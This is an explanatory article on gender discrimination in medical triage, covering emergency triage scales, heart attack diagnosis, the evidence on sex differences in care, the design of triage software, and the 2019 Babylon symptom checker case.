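# Gender discrimination in medical triage by algorithm

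## Triage, heart attacks and the software that sorts patients

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. Emergency departments do it because more people arrive than the staff can see at once, and telephone advice lines and health apps do it too. For most of its history, only nurses and doctors did triage, but software now does part of the job. Some programs have people answer questions about their symptoms at home, and others score patients when they arrive at the hospital or suggest an urgency level to the nurse. Gender discrimination in triage by algorithm occurs when such a program treats patients worse because of their sex, or applies a rule that burdens one sex without good reason.

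Heart attacks are the clearest test case for gender bias in triage. Minutes matter, the early signs are often vague, and doctors miss the diagnosis more often in women than in men. A program built from past medical decisions can repeat that error across all the patients it sorts.

### How a nurse assigns urgency

Most emergency nurses in the United States use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent. Two emergency physicians, Richard Wuerz and David Eitel, devised it in 1998. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports that 94% of US emergency departments use it, while *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of over 70%.

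The nurse makes up to four decisions, in a fixed order:

- **Decision A.** Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention now, such as a breathing tube or an electric shock to the heart? If so, the level is 1.
- **Decision B.** Is the patient at high risk of getting worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress? If so, the level is 2. Chest pain that suggests acute coronary syndrome (a sudden blockage or narrowing of the blood supply to the heart, heart attacks included) belongs here when the patient is otherwise stable.
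- **Decision C.** How many kinds of hospital resource will the patient probably use? Blood tests count as one kind and an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, as another. A physical examination or a tablet counts for nothing. Two or more kinds make level 3, one makes level 4, none makes level 5.
- **Decision D.** Are the vital signs worrying? In an adult, a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or blood oxygen below 92% should make the nurse consider a higher level.

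The scale sets no maximum waiting time for each level, unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales.

Suppose a 58-year-old arrives with nausea, tiredness, an aching jaw and normal vital signs. The same patient could be given three different triage levels, depending on the nurse's judgment. If the nurse suspects the heart, the answer at decision B is yes and the nurse assigns level 2. If the nurse thinks it is a stomach upset but expects to order blood tests and an ECG to be safe, the patient gets level 3. If the nurse expects to give only a tablet for the nausea, the patient gets level 5.

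Nurses often get such judgements wrong. In studies that the Emergency Nurses Association cites, nurses' accuracy was 59% for the scale as a whole and about 43% at decision B. The association warns that bias about race, age or gender can lead nurses to overlook critical cues.

Undertriage gives a patient a lower urgency than the illness warrants, which delays care and leads to more complications and deaths. Overtriage gives a patient too high an urgency. It does that patient little harm, but it uses up beds and staff, so other people wait longer. Long waits are associated with higher mortality, so overtriage can harm patients further down the queue.

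Sax and colleagues measured undertriage and overtriage in 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. They counted patients whom nurses had assigned to level 3 as undertriaged if they turned out to need a critical intervention, and patients assigned to level 2 or 3 as overtriaged if they used fewer than two kinds of resource. By these definitions, nurses undertriaged 3.3% of visits and overtriaged 28.9%. The undertriage rate is low only because critical illness is rare, since triage identified 66% of the patients who were critically ill.

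This measure of triage accuracy depends on the care patients went on to receive, so it can miss mistakes in triaging heart attacks. A patient whose heart attack nobody recognised, and who went home after a blood test and an X-ray, had no critical intervention and would count as correctly triaged.

### What a heart attack is, and how doctors find it

Usually, a fatty deposit in the wall of a coronary artery, one of the vessels that feed the heart, ruptures or erodes. A clot forms there and partly or completely blocks the artery, and the heart muscle beyond it begins to die. *Guideline for the Management of Patients With Acute Coronary Syndromes* (Rao, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2025), published jointly by the main American heart and emergency-medicine bodies, treats the condition as a continuum. The mildest form is unstable angina, in which blood flow falls without significant muscle death.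 The most severe is the STEMI, a heart attack that typically involves a completely blocked artery and raises the ST segment of the ECG trace. A heart attack without that raised segment is an NSTEMI.

Chest pain or pressure is the most common heart attack symptom in both men and women, according to HealthLink BC's *Symptoms of a heart attack*, a Canadian public health page. Other symptoms include sweating, shortness of breath, nausea, light-headedness, and pain in the back, jaw, arms or upper belly. Women are somewhat more likely than men to have breathlessness, tiredness, nausea, and back or jaw pain. MedlinePlus, the US government's health site, notes that some patients, including women, older adults and people with diabetes, have little or no chest pain. Most people who come to hospital with chest pain turn out not to have a heart attack, so a department cannot send all of them to the front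 of the queue.

Doctors diagnose heart attacks mainly with two tests. The first is the ECG, which staff should record and interpret within ten minutes of the patient's arrival. A normal first ECG does not rule out a heart attack. In one large American registry, 11% of patients with a STEMI had a first ECG that did not show it. The second test measures troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. The level takes time to rise, so staff repeat the test after one to two hours with high-sensitivity versions and after three to six hours with older ones.

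Doctors already take sex into account when reading both tests. In two of the ECG's chest leads, an ST segment must be raised by 1.5 millimetres to count as a STEMI in a woman, and by 2 millimetres in a man, or 2.5 if he is under 40. Some troponin tests have different cutoffs for men and women.

Doctors usually treat a STEMI by threading a thin tube into the blocked artery and opening it, ideally within 90 minutes of the patient's first contact with medical staff. Rao and colleagues report that each further 30 minutes of delay is associated with a 7.5% rise in the relative risk of death within a year. For a patient whose risk was 10%, a half-hour delay would mean a risk of about 10.75%. Triage happens before nearly all of this, and the level a patient is given based on a few symptoms can decide how soon staff run the tests that would show whether that level was right.

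### Four kinds of triage software

The oldest design is the fixed question tree. Clinicians write the questions and branches in advance, and the program follows them. England's National Health Service (NHS) uses such a system, NHS Pathways, for its 111 advice line, its 111 website and half of the country's ambulance services. On the phone, a specially trained call handler without a clinical qualification reads the questions from a screen. According to NHS Pathways' *How it works*, the first questions cover life-threatening problems: consciousness, breathing, choking, fits, and conditions that callers often name themselves, such as a heart attack. A serious enough answer sends an ambulance and ends the questioning. Otherwise the handler chooses the affected area on a body map, and each answer determines the next question until the call reaches an endpoint, which specifies what level of care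 the patient needs and how soon.

The website works the same way without the handler. Users enter their age, sex, postcode and main symptom, choosing from about 120 topics, and receive advice that ranges from calling an ambulance to looking after themselves at home, but no diagnosis. The site handles one symptom at a time, and the NHS tells people with several to pick the one that bothers them most. The 58-year-old with nausea and an aching jaw would have to choose between them, and the two choices might lead down different branches. Question trees are in routine national use, and Pathways supports more than 15 million calls a year, according to the Royal College of General Practitioners' page *NHS pathways national clinical governance group*. They also make it easier to look for discrimination, because an auditor with access to the tree can read every branch.

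The second kind of symptom checker calculates probabilities. One of the best known is Ada, an app that appeared in 2016. The user enters symptoms and personal details and answers increasingly specific questions. Ada then lists possible causes, with an estimate of how many people with those symptoms have each one. *Does an App a Day Keep the Doctor Away?* (Zawati and Lang, 2024) reported that Ada claimed more than 13 million active users. Babylon, a British rival, worked in a similar way, and its advice to women with heart attack symptoms led to a public dispute.

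Calculations like these generally start from a base rate, which is how common a condition is in a group before anyone considers the individual's symptoms. In an invented example, 1 in 100 people who report nausea in one group are having a heart attack, compared with 4 in 100 in another. A patient from each group then also reports jaw pain, which we can suppose is four times as common in people having a heart attack as in the rest. The first patient's odds of having a heart attack rise from 1:99 to 4:99, a probability of about 4%. The second patient's rise from 4:96 to 16:96, or about 14%. A program that recommends an ambulance above 10% would recommend one only for the second patient, even though both reported the same symptoms.

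*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, 2026), a systematic review of 27 studies, found that symptom checkers generally favoured catching serious illness over avoiding false alarms. Most are still consumer products that people use before they reach a clinician.

The third kind learns from hospital records. Developers use a large number of past visits to fit a statistical model that predicts what happened later, such as a transfer to intensive care, from what staff knew on arrival. They then apply the model to new patients. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) describes one widely available set of such records, which covers about 425,000 emergency stays at a Boston hospital between 2011 and 2019. The records include each patient's age, gender, race, vital signs, main complaint, pain score, triage level and diagnoses, and where the patient went next. Such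 a model typically produces a risk score, which the hospital can convert into a suggested triage level.

Some hospitals already use these models. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Cheng, 2026) summarises Taylor and colleagues' evaluation of a tool that advised triage nurses during real shifts. With its help, nurses identified patients who needed critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster.

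The wider evidence is promising but thinner than the headline scores suggest. Across four studies of adult emergency patients, Ashour calculated a pooled area under the curve of 0.874. This means that, given one random patient who later became critically ill and another who did not, the model rates the first as riskier about 87% of the time. In the four studies that allowed a direct comparison, the models scored 0.065 to 0.120 higher than conventional triage. Even with a good ranking, someone must still decide where to draw the line between urgent and not urgent. For every 10,000 visits, Ashour projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms. Ashour concluded that hospitals need trials at several sites, and checks on each group of patients, before they adopt the models routinely.

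Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the fourth kind. They learn from huge amounts of text, and nobody needs to write a tree or define a list of inputs. A nurse can paste in a triage note and ask for an urgency level. Young and Matthews did this on a large scale with five models, including Google's Gemini-3-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-Nano. For each patient, the models received a short description with name, age, gender, race, vital signs, complaint and medicines, and had to return an ESI level from 1 to 5.

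As of 2026, emergency rooms are only starting to test chatbots for triage, according to *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026). Meanwhile, a growing number of people already ask a language model whether their symptoms need a doctor. The answers are free text and vary from one occasion to the next, which makes them hard to evaluate for use in a medical device.

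*Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models* (Bontrup, 2026) tested 16 "decision models", which assign a probability to each of a fixed set of triage categories. The best model sorted 72.1% of 233 invented cases correctly. On 10,000 real cases, the highest agreement with an existing triage algorithm was 56.1%, though agreement is a weaker standard than accuracy because the existing algorithm also makes mistakes. The models did better at the narrower task of spotting emergencies early. With a 5% margin of error, the best one could determine whether a case was an emergency for about half of users. Bontrup concluded that such models could shorten a symptom assessment but should not replace the triage engine.

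England's NHS App will use AI to direct patients to a family doctor, a pharmacy or an emergency department. Stan (2026) reports in *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* that the plan is to reach 200,000 people in the first year, and that health leaders question the evidence behind it. The full rollout is due by April 2028, according to *NHS to Deploy AI for Patient Triage in Digital App* (GMJ News, 2026).

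### Sex and gender

Sex is a biological classification based on chromosomes, hormones and anatomy. Gender includes the social roles and expectations attached to being a man or a woman, and a person's own sense of identity. Both can affect what happens to a patient with a heart attack. The lower ST threshold for women reflects sex, while a nurse's assumption that a woman with chest pain is probably anxious reflects gender.

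Triage systems rarely distinguish sex from gender. The NHS 111 website asks for the user's sex, the body map in NHS Pathways varies with the patient's "gender", and the Boston records have a gender field that serves much the same purpose. For a transgender patient, the single value entered might reflect either, and the software cannot determine which.

Below, "sex" means that recorded entry, whatever it is called on the form, and "gender" is used where a source means a social role or stereotype. "Gender discrimination" is an exception because it is the common name for worse treatment because of sex.

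## How heart attack care differs between women and men

Studies comparing men's and women's heart care follow one of two groups of patients, and the choice affects the results. Some follow everyone who arrives with chest pain. Most of these patients have nothing wrong with their hearts, so giving women lower urgency may be right if fewer of them are ill. Other studies follow only patients diagnosed with acute coronary syndrome. These patients all needed treatment, which makes the comparison easier to interpret, but the group leaves out patients whose heart attacks went undiagnosed.

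### Before the hospital

Women with heart attacks tend to reach medical help later than men. *Unequal Relief*, a paper on pain relief in emergency departments, cites data on more than a million patients with acute coronary syndrome and reports that women took longer to get from first symptom to first medical contact. According to *Acute coronary syndromes across the lifespan of women*, a medical review, some women delay seeking help because they do not recognise the symptoms or are caring for someone else. Clinicians and ambulance crews may also attribute a woman's symptoms to something other than her heart.

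Care also differs once an ambulance arrives. Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Sex Differences in Epidemiology, Care, and Outcomes*, studied 256,901 ambulance calls for chest pain in the Australian state of Victoria between 2015 and 2019, half of them for women. They used a statistical model to compare women with otherwise similar men. Crews were less likely to take women to hospital, give them aspirin or pain relief, or record an ECG. At the hospital, women were less likely to see emergency staff within the target time.

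### Triage and waiting

Banco and colleagues examined a national US sample of 4,152 emergency visits for chest pain by adults aged 18 to 55, from 2014 to 2018. Women waited an average of 48 minutes to see a clinician and men 37, according to American Heart Association News' *Women and Black adults wait longer to be seen in the ER* (2022). Hospitals admitted 12.4% of the women and 17.9% of the men. The gap in waiting times was larger between women of colour, who waited about 58 minutes, and white men, who waited 34.

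TCTMD's *Acute MI Workup in Emergency Departments Varies by Sex and Race*, a cardiology news site's report on the same study, states that nurses classed 19.1% of women and 23.3% of men as needing immediate or emergency care, and that staff recorded an ECG for 74.2% of women and 78.8% of men. Both gaps disappeared when the researchers adjusted for clinical features, but women still waited longer and were less likely to be admitted. Only 1.4% of the patients had a heart attack, too few to compare diagnoses by sex. The data also did not include what happened to patients afterwards, so the longer waits might have been appropriate, as C. Noel Bairey Merz, a cardiologist who did not work on the study, pointed out.

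*Patient Demographic Factors in Emergency Department Triage Acuity and Care Timeliness* (2026), a conference abstract on 5,788 adults under 65 with chest pain at one American teaching hospital, reports a smaller gap. Women's odds of getting ESI level 2 instead of level 3 were 12% lower than men's. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 22% lower to 1% lower. The researchers adjusted for age, race, body mass index, vital signs and some social factors. They did not list past heart disease or type of pain, either of which could explain a gap of that size.

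In some emergency departments, women and men wait almost equally long for triage. *Sex Differences in Time to Triage in the Emergency Department* (Hindiyeh, Kurd and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,447 visits to a Jerusalem hospital for any complaint. Women reached a triage nurse after 10.9 minutes on average and men after 10.3. The 0.6-minute gap was statistically significant because the sample was so large, but the researchers judged it too small to affect care.

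The largest recent triage study, *Short‐Term Outcomes and Sex‐Based Analysis Following Chest Pain Presentations to Emergency Departments* (Stewart, Lu and colleagues, 2026), linked the emergency, hospital and death records of 64,404 adults who came to emergency departments in Western Australia with chest pain between 2016 and 2020. Triage nurses used the five-level Australasian scale, on which level 1 is the most urgent and chest pain that sounds cardiac is level 2. They gave level 2 to about 85% of both men and women. Men were more likely to get level 1 (2.0% versus 0.9%), and women were more likely to get level 3 (11.3% versus 9.5%). These differences remained when the researchers compared men and women matched on age and medical history.

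However, the men were about twice as likely to be seriously ill. Within 30 days, 9.2% of men and 4.5% of women had received a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome or died. Among patients at level 2, the figures were 9.4% for men and 4.6% for women, so nurses were more cautious with women relative to their risk.

Stewart and colleagues then looked only at people who went on to have a heart event or die, matching 1,213 men with 1,213 women. The difference in triage levels was no longer statistically significant. Nurses gave level 3 or lower to 44 of these women (3.6%) and 28 of the men (2.3%), and a standard calculation puts the true difference between zero and about 2.7 percentage points. This is good evidence against a large gap among the patients who most needed urgent care, but it doesn't rule out a small one. The comparison also leaves out women who survived a heart attack that nobody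 recognised. Those heart attacks are missing from the records, which affects any software trained on them.

In a Dutch study, women were triaged more cautiously than men. Manten, Hummel and colleagues (2025), in *Sex differences in chest pain presentation, triage assessment, and outcomes*, studied 1,802 people who contacted an out-of-hours family doctor service in Alkmaar about chest pain in 2017, as part of the TRACE project. A trained assistant asked a fixed series of questions, and a program turned the answers into an urgency level from 1 to 5 without taking the patient's sex into account. Assistants could overrule the program after consulting a doctor. They changed the level for 16.4% of women and 12.9% of men, more often lowering it than raising it.

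Similar shares of women (60.4%) and men (57.0%) had a final urgency level in the top two. But among patients whose outcome the researchers could trace, 5.4% of women had acute coronary syndrome, compared with 8.5% of men. Manten and colleagues concluded that triage was overly cautious for women. In two other Dutch studies, by Wouters and colleagues and by van der Meer and colleagues, urgency was also nearly identical for both sexes, while about 8% of women and 14% of men had acute coronary syndrome.

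In Alkmaar, 33 of 46 women who were having a heart event (72%) received the top urgency level, compared with 34 of 53 men (64%), but the groups are too small to show that women did better. The researchers also lacked outcomes for 18% of patients, did not include people who called an ambulance directly, and could not rule out missed heart attacks among patients who were not referred to hospital.

### Missed heart attacks and the "seven times" claim

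Heart Sisters (2014) made a much more dramatic claim than any of these figures in the blog post *When your “significant EKG changes” are missed*, writing that doctors are seven times more likely to misdiagnose and send home a woman under 55 who is having a heart attack than a man who is having one. Cassella (2026) repeated the figure in a science news article, *Young Women Are 7 Times More Likely Than Men to Be Sent Home*. One link in Cassella's sentence leads to a study by Banco and colleagues, which had too few heart attacks to compare diagnoses in men and women.

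*Missed diagnoses of acute cardiac ischemia in the emergency department* (Pope et al., 2000) covers 10,689 patients who came to ten US hospitals with chest pain or other symptoms that suggested a heart problem. Of these, 889 had a heart attack and 966 had unstable angina, the milder form of acute coronary syndrome. Emergency departments mistakenly sent home 19 of the patients with heart attacks and 22 of those with unstable angina, just over 2% of each group. Women under 55 had 6.7 times the odds of being sent home by mistake.

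The result is real but very imprecise, because it depends on only 41 patients mistakenly sent home. The odds ratio is 6.7, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 32.5. If the usual risk of being sent home by mistake were 2%, that odds ratio would raise it to about 12%, but the interval would allow anything from about 3% to 40%. The figure also covers heart attacks and unstable angina together. When Pope and colleagues analysed heart attacks alone, the significant risk factors they reported were being nonwhite and having a normal or inconclusive ECG, and being a young woman was not among them. The claim that young women are seven times likelier to be sent home "during a heart attack" therefore goes beyond the study.

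Newer figures mostly show the same pattern, but the gaps are far smaller. *Challenges and Burdens in the Coronary Artery Disease Care Pathway*, a review, cites a study in which doctors misdiagnosed acute coronary syndrome in 5% of women and 3% of men. In Western Australia, emergency departments sent home 41 of the 1,411 women (2.9%) and 76 of the 3,017 men (2.5%) who went on to have a heart event or die within 30 days. Neither comparison is specific to women under 55, so the gap could still be larger in that group.

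Doctors also miss heart disease before it becomes an emergency. *Gender disparities in delayed angina diagnosis* used twenty years of US national survey data that included a standard questionnaire about angina, the chest pain caused by narrowed coronary arteries. Among people whose answers suggested angina, women were less likely than men to have been diagnosed with coronary disease. The gap also existed among people who later died of heart disease, which makes it less likely that the women's pain had other causes more often.

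### Treatment and survival

Once doctors have diagnosed a heart attack, they treat women less intensively than men. The broadest recent survey of treatment gaps is Veenhuizen and O'Malley's *Measured treatment differences between sexes and genders* (September 2026), a scoping review, which maps the research on a question without combining the results into one estimate. It covers 41 papers from 2018 to 2023 that compared the care of real male and female patients, 15 of them on the heart and blood vessels. Of 38 studies that looked back through patient records, 33 found a statistically significant difference in treatment, as did 25 of the 29 that adjusted for other factors.

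The heart studies fairly consistently found that women were less likely than men to receive tests and treatments. In Jackson and colleagues' 2020 study, which the reviewers rated as having a low risk of bias, women's odds of having angiography, an X-ray that shows where the coronary arteries have narrowed, were 34% lower than men's after adjustment. Their odds of having a procedure to open the artery were 40% lower. Araújo and colleagues found 39% lower odds of angiography for women with a STEMI, the most severe type of heart attack. For women with an NSTEMI the odds were 21% lower, a gap that could have been due to chance. Several other studies found that doctors prescribed fewer statins, which lower cholesterol, to women.

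The 33 studies did not all find women worse off. Women with dementia, for example, were more likely to receive drugs for it. The number of studies with significant results also does not measure the size of a typical gap. Veenhuizen and O'Malley used search terms such as "gender bias" and "sex disparities", so they were more likely to find papers written about a difference than papers in which sex turned out not to matter. Thirteen of the record studies did not describe the patients' other illnesses. The reviewers wrote that they could not determine whether unfairness or something else caused the differences, and that patients' own choices might contribute.

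Large national datasets show a similar treatment gap. *Sex differences in ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction patients* cites an analysis by Huber and colleagues of 224,249 Swiss hospital stays, in which 30% of men and 24% of women had angiography. In a Korean registry of 13,104 heart attack patients, doctors were less likely to open blocked arteries or give statins when the patient was a woman, and *Gender Differences in All-Cause Mortality after Acute Myocardial Infarction* reports that these gaps were larger among younger patients.

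The evidence on death is more mixed. In Victoria, women with a STEMI were more likely than men to die, both within 30 days and in the longer term, but among all chest pain patients, women were less likely to die. The Swiss STEMI study found no substantial difference in outcomes. It also cites a Dutch registry in which a difference in deaths was no longer significant after adjustment for age, and Eastern European data showing somewhat higher mortality among younger women. In Veenhuizen and O'Malley's review, most of the heart studies that examined deaths found no significant difference.

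### What could cause a gap without bias

Much of this evidence is compatible with clinicians treating men and women by the same standard. Women who have heart attacks are usually older than men who do. In Western Australia, the women who had a heart event or died were 72 on average and the men 66, and more of the women had heart failure, high blood pressure or diabetes. *Sex Disparities in Cardiovascular Disease* reports that women's coronary arteries are narrower and that women have a higher risk of complications, including bleeding where the tube enters the body. A doctor might reasonably hesitate longer before an invasive procedure on such a patient, and some patients will refuse it.

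The type of disease differs too. Women are more likely to have chest pain without a blocked coronary artery, because the problem lies in smaller vessels that angiography does not show well. Heart attacks in younger women more often have causes other than fatty deposits. These women also have fewer of the usual risk factors, such as smoking, obesity and high cholesterol, so clinicians who rely on those factors have less reason to suspect a heart attack.

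A lower rate of heart attacks among women with chest pain could explain much of the gap in testing and admission. ReachMD's *Sex Differences in Acute Chest Pain Care in a US ED Cohort* (2026) describes 40,979 chest pain patients at 25 American emergency departments that followed the same troponin procedure. Within 30 days, 2.4% of women and 5.2% of men had a heart attack or died. Doctors ordered further heart tests for 14.9% of women and 19.6% of men, so women's odds of being tested were about 28% lower. After adjustment for heart disease risk factors and the first troponin result, the odds were only 7% lower, so most of the original gap was associated with differences in how likely the patients were to be ill.

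Researchers have tried to measure the remaining gap for the artery-opening procedure. *Age and gender disparities in administration of opioid for cardiac chest pain* cites an estimate that gender disparity accounts for about a third of women's lower use of it. Such estimates depend on which factors researchers adjust for. Leaving out a factor that matters, such as frailty, will overstate bias, but adjustment can also hide bias. If a nurse records a woman's pain as "not cardiac" because she is a woman, and the researcher then adjusts for the type of pain, part of the nurse's bias will look like a difference in symptoms.

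Age and illness also don't explain some of the findings. If doctors treated women less mainly because they were older and frailer, the treatment gap should be smaller among young patients, but in Korea it was larger. Hindiyeh and colleagues cite a four-step hospital programme that standardised STEMI care, including a checklist and immediate transfer to the room where doctors open the artery. Women's 30-day death rate had been 6.1 percentage points higher than men's, and the programme cut the difference to 3.2 points. Standard procedures cannot change a patient's age or the width of the arteries, so differences in care probably caused part of the original gap.

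In a study described by TCTMD, men and women with heart attacks had similar death rates when a female emergency physician treated them, but women had a higher risk of death when the physician was male. Biological differences between women and men would not explain this pattern on their own. However, hospitals do not assign doctors at random, so the patients treated by male and female physicians may have differed in other ways.

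### Are women's symptoms "atypical"?

Doctors have long called women's heart attack symptoms "atypical", and many still do. In *Females at a Clear Disadvantage with Postoperative Myocardial Infarction Symptoms*, Guethoff, Kraft and colleagues (2024) asked German surgeons and medical students why colleagues might underestimate heart attacks in women. The most common answer, from 48% of respondents, was that women's symptoms are atypical. *Gender-Based Disparities in the Evaluation and Management of Acute Coronary Syndromes*, a 2026 editorial, describes breathlessness, vomiting and jaw discomfort as women's most common presentation.

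Women report nausea, tiredness and jaw pain somewhat more often than men, and there are some other differences in symptoms. In a Canadian study, summarised by NEJM Clinician, of 970 emergency patients with chest pain, 37% of women and 46% of men described pain with the features doctors consider typical.

But chest pain is the main symptom in both women and men. Cassella cites recent studies in which more than 90% of both women and men with heart attacks reported it. Manten and colleagues found few differences in how men and women described chest pain to the Dutch service. Women were more likely to report pain behind the breastbone, the classic location. Women whose heart problems doctors later confirmed did not describe significantly different symptoms from the men, though there were only 99 such patients.

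For triage, how common a symptom is matters less than how well it distinguishes heart attacks from other conditions. Researchers compared 34 characteristics of chest pain in 1,679 men and 796 women who came to emergency departments in Spain, Italy and Switzerland with symptoms that suggested a heart attack. They found that these characteristics identified heart attacks about equally well in both sexes. According to the NEJM Clinician commentary on the study, serious flaws undermined this conclusion. Because the study included only patients with suspicious symptoms, it could not show how often women with heart attacks arrive with symptoms that don't raise suspicion.

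Every study of chest pain patients in this section has the same limitation. The 58-year-old with nausea, tiredness and an aching jaw would not be in any of them unless the nurse also wrote down "chest pain". Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that they would have missed heart attack patients who arrived with a different complaint. If women are more likely than men to have a heart attack without chest pain, as several authors believe, these studies underestimate how often triage fails women.

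"Atypical" is a poor description of women's heart attack symptoms. It suggests that women usually lack chest pain, when most have it along with other symptoms. It can also mean "different from the textbook case" or "probably not the heart", so a doctor who uses it in the first sense may lead a colleague to dismiss the patient. Doctors label women's chest pain "noncardiac" more often than men's, according to *The 2021 AHA/ACC Guideline for the Evaluation and Diagnosis of Chest Pain*, a commentary on the American guideline. The guideline itself recommends asking women about the accompanying symptoms that are more common in women. The 2023 European guideline drops the distinction between typical and atypical, as Guethoff and colleagues note, and has doctors class symptoms as cardiac, possibly cardiac or probably not cardiac.

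### Experiments that change only the patient's sex

Researchers cannot fully separate bias from biology using medical records, because the men and women in them differ in age, illness, symptoms and how they describe pain, and researchers can adjust only for what staff wrote down. To avoid this problem, researchers can run an experiment in which clinicians read a written case, called a vignette, that varies only in the patient's apparent sex. They assign the versions at random, so the two groups of clinicians are similar on average. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference can be attributed to the patient's apparent sex.

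In *Do emergency medicine health care workers rate triage level of chest pain differently*, Coisy and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment in which 1,563 emergency doctors, trainees and nurses read the same account of a patient with chest pain. Each saw one of eight pictures of a man or a woman of White, Black, North African or southeast Asian appearance, and rated the urgency from 1 to 5. Staff put men in the top two levels 62% of the time and women 49% of the time, a gap of 13 percentage points (confidence interval 8 to 18). They also gave high urgency to Black patients less often than to White patients (47% versus 58%).

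That gap is much larger than the one between women's and men's triage levels in Western Australia or the Netherlands, but the settings are very different. Coisy and colleagues' participants rated a picture and a short text, and could not question a patient or watch vital signs change. A vague case also leaves more room for judgement than a clear one. Some of the gap could come from how ill a particular person looked, because there were only four pictures of each sex, although the researchers standardised the images.

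Guethoff and colleagues ran a similar test on diagnosis. They asked surgeons to diagnose a 62-year-old smoker with high blood pressure and obesity who was in pain after an operation, described as either a man or a woman. At the first question, 56% of surgeons mentioned a heart attack for the man, compared with 32% for the woman. They were also more likely to propose tests, instead of reassurance, for the man (94% against 76%). By the end of the survey, after more symptoms had been given, 86% had named a heart attack for the man and 80% for the woman, which is not a significant difference. In this case, the woman's sex mostly delayed the diagnosis, but delay is harmful in a heart attack.

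This experiment is weaker than Coisy and colleagues' because its random assignment partly failed. The website assigned the two versions equally, but 186 people began the man's case and only 80 began the woman's. Nobody knows why, and the surgeons who continued with the woman's case may have differed from those who gave up. About 80% of participants were women, many of them probably recruited through a network of female surgeons, so the figures do not represent all German surgeons. Female surgeons were more likely than male surgeons to mention a heart attack, whichever patient they saw.

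Older experiments produced similar results. Hindiyeh and colleagues cite research in which emergency nurses judged that a middle-aged man needed urgent triage more than a woman of the same age did, and Guethoff and colleagues cite video vignettes in which family doctors ordered fewer heart tests for women. Not every study of clinicians' judgement finds a difference by sex, however. *Accuracy in ED triage for symptoms of acute myocardial infarction* reports that nurses triaged correctly 54% of the time, and that the significant predictors of accuracy were the patient's race, whether the patient had chest pain, and the nurse's age.

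The vignettes show that clinicians respond differently to a man and a woman with the same symptoms, but not why. One nurse may assume that a woman with chest pain is anxious. Another may know that fewer women than men with chest pain turn out to have a heart attack, and treat the patient's sex as evidence, as a program does when it starts from a base rate. Both nurses would rate the woman's case as less urgent, which would be a mistake on the American and Australasian scales because chest pain that sounds cardiac belongs at level 2 for either sex.

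## The Babylon symptom checker case

In early September 2019, a British hospital doctor who posted on Twitter as Dr Murphy described the same patient twice to the symptom checker of Babylon Health, a London company. The patient was a smoker of about 60 with sudden chest pain and nausea, entered once as a woman and once as a man.

Sharkey's *A GP App Endorsed By The NHS Has Been Criticised* summarises The Times newspaper's report on the case. The software suggested that the woman, aged 60, was having a panic attack or had pain from inflammation, and advised her to contact her family doctor (GP) within six hours if the symptoms lasted. It advised the man to go to A&E (the emergency department) with a suspected heart attack. Undark's *Medical Advice From a Bot*, a magazine feature from December 2019, gives the patient's age as 59 and the woman's suggested causes as depression or a panic attack,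 but it also reports that only the man got a warning about his heart.

Ali Parsa, a former investment banker, founded Babylon in 2013, and by late 2019 the company counted more than 1.7 million uses of its symptom checker. GP at Hand, its online practice for NHS patients, grew to 90,000 members in roughly two years, a company manager told MedCity News (*Babylon continues buying spree with another California-based practice*, 2021). Matt Hancock, then the health secretary, publicly praised the service.

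### How the software chose its advice

Babylon had published an outline of its method in June 2018. *A comparative study of artificial intelligence and human doctors* (Razzaki, Baker and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by company staff, described a version that Babylon had not yet released, so the program Dr Murphy tested may have differed in its details.

Babylon's symptom checker was built around a network linking diseases, symptoms and risk factors. Medical experts drew the links and estimated how often each disease causes each symptom. The base rates came from epidemiological data where available. When a user entered symptoms, the program calculated how probable each disease was, then asked the question that would best help confirm or rule out the most probable ones.

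The program used a separate calculation to choose among six options: call an ambulance, go to A&E, see a GP within six hours, see a GP within a week, visit a pharmacy, or manage at home. For each option, it calculated the expected harm from the probability of every disease and the harm a patient with that disease would suffer by following the advice. It then added a penalty for overtriage and recommended the option with the lowest total.

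This could lead the program to give the man and the woman different advice, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that sending a heart attack patient to a GP counts as 100 units of harm and sending the same patient to A&E counts as 10. Sending someone without a heart attack to A&E counts as 5, and sending that person to a GP counts as 0. If the probability of a heart attack is 4%, the expected harm is 4 for the GP and 5.2 for A&E, so the program recommends the GP. At 8%, the expected harm is 8 for the GP and 5.4 for A&E, so it recommends A&E. The recommendation changes at about 5.3%. A twofold difference in probability between the sexes is realistic, given the Western Australian figures.

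The program listed a possible condition only if it passed a threshold that combined probability with severity, so a heart attack could be missing from the list even though the program had evaluated it. For certain combinations of "red-flag" symptoms, fixed rules determined the advice regardless of the probable cause. Razzaki and colleagues did not publish the rules, the thresholds or the harm values. But the two patients received different advice, so either no rule covered sudden chest pain with nausea in a smoker or the rule depended on sex.

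### Babylon's defence

According to Sharkey, Babylon wrote in a blog post, "We know that it looked bad. But we can explain it." The company said the symptom checker was "absolutely not a diagnostic tool" and was "not designed to highlight an unlikely and worst-case scenario". Its purpose was to give information about conditions that matched the symptoms. A patient forum post, *Following from several other posts about gender bias, I offer this*, quotes Babylon's explanation that the checker "works on the basis of probability", using epidemiological data from many studies to display the closest matches among hundreds of conditions. Babylon acknowledged that health care is biased against women and promised to correct any "research bias" it found in its sources. The poster also discusses a comparison in which a woman of 59 has the same risk as a man of 44.

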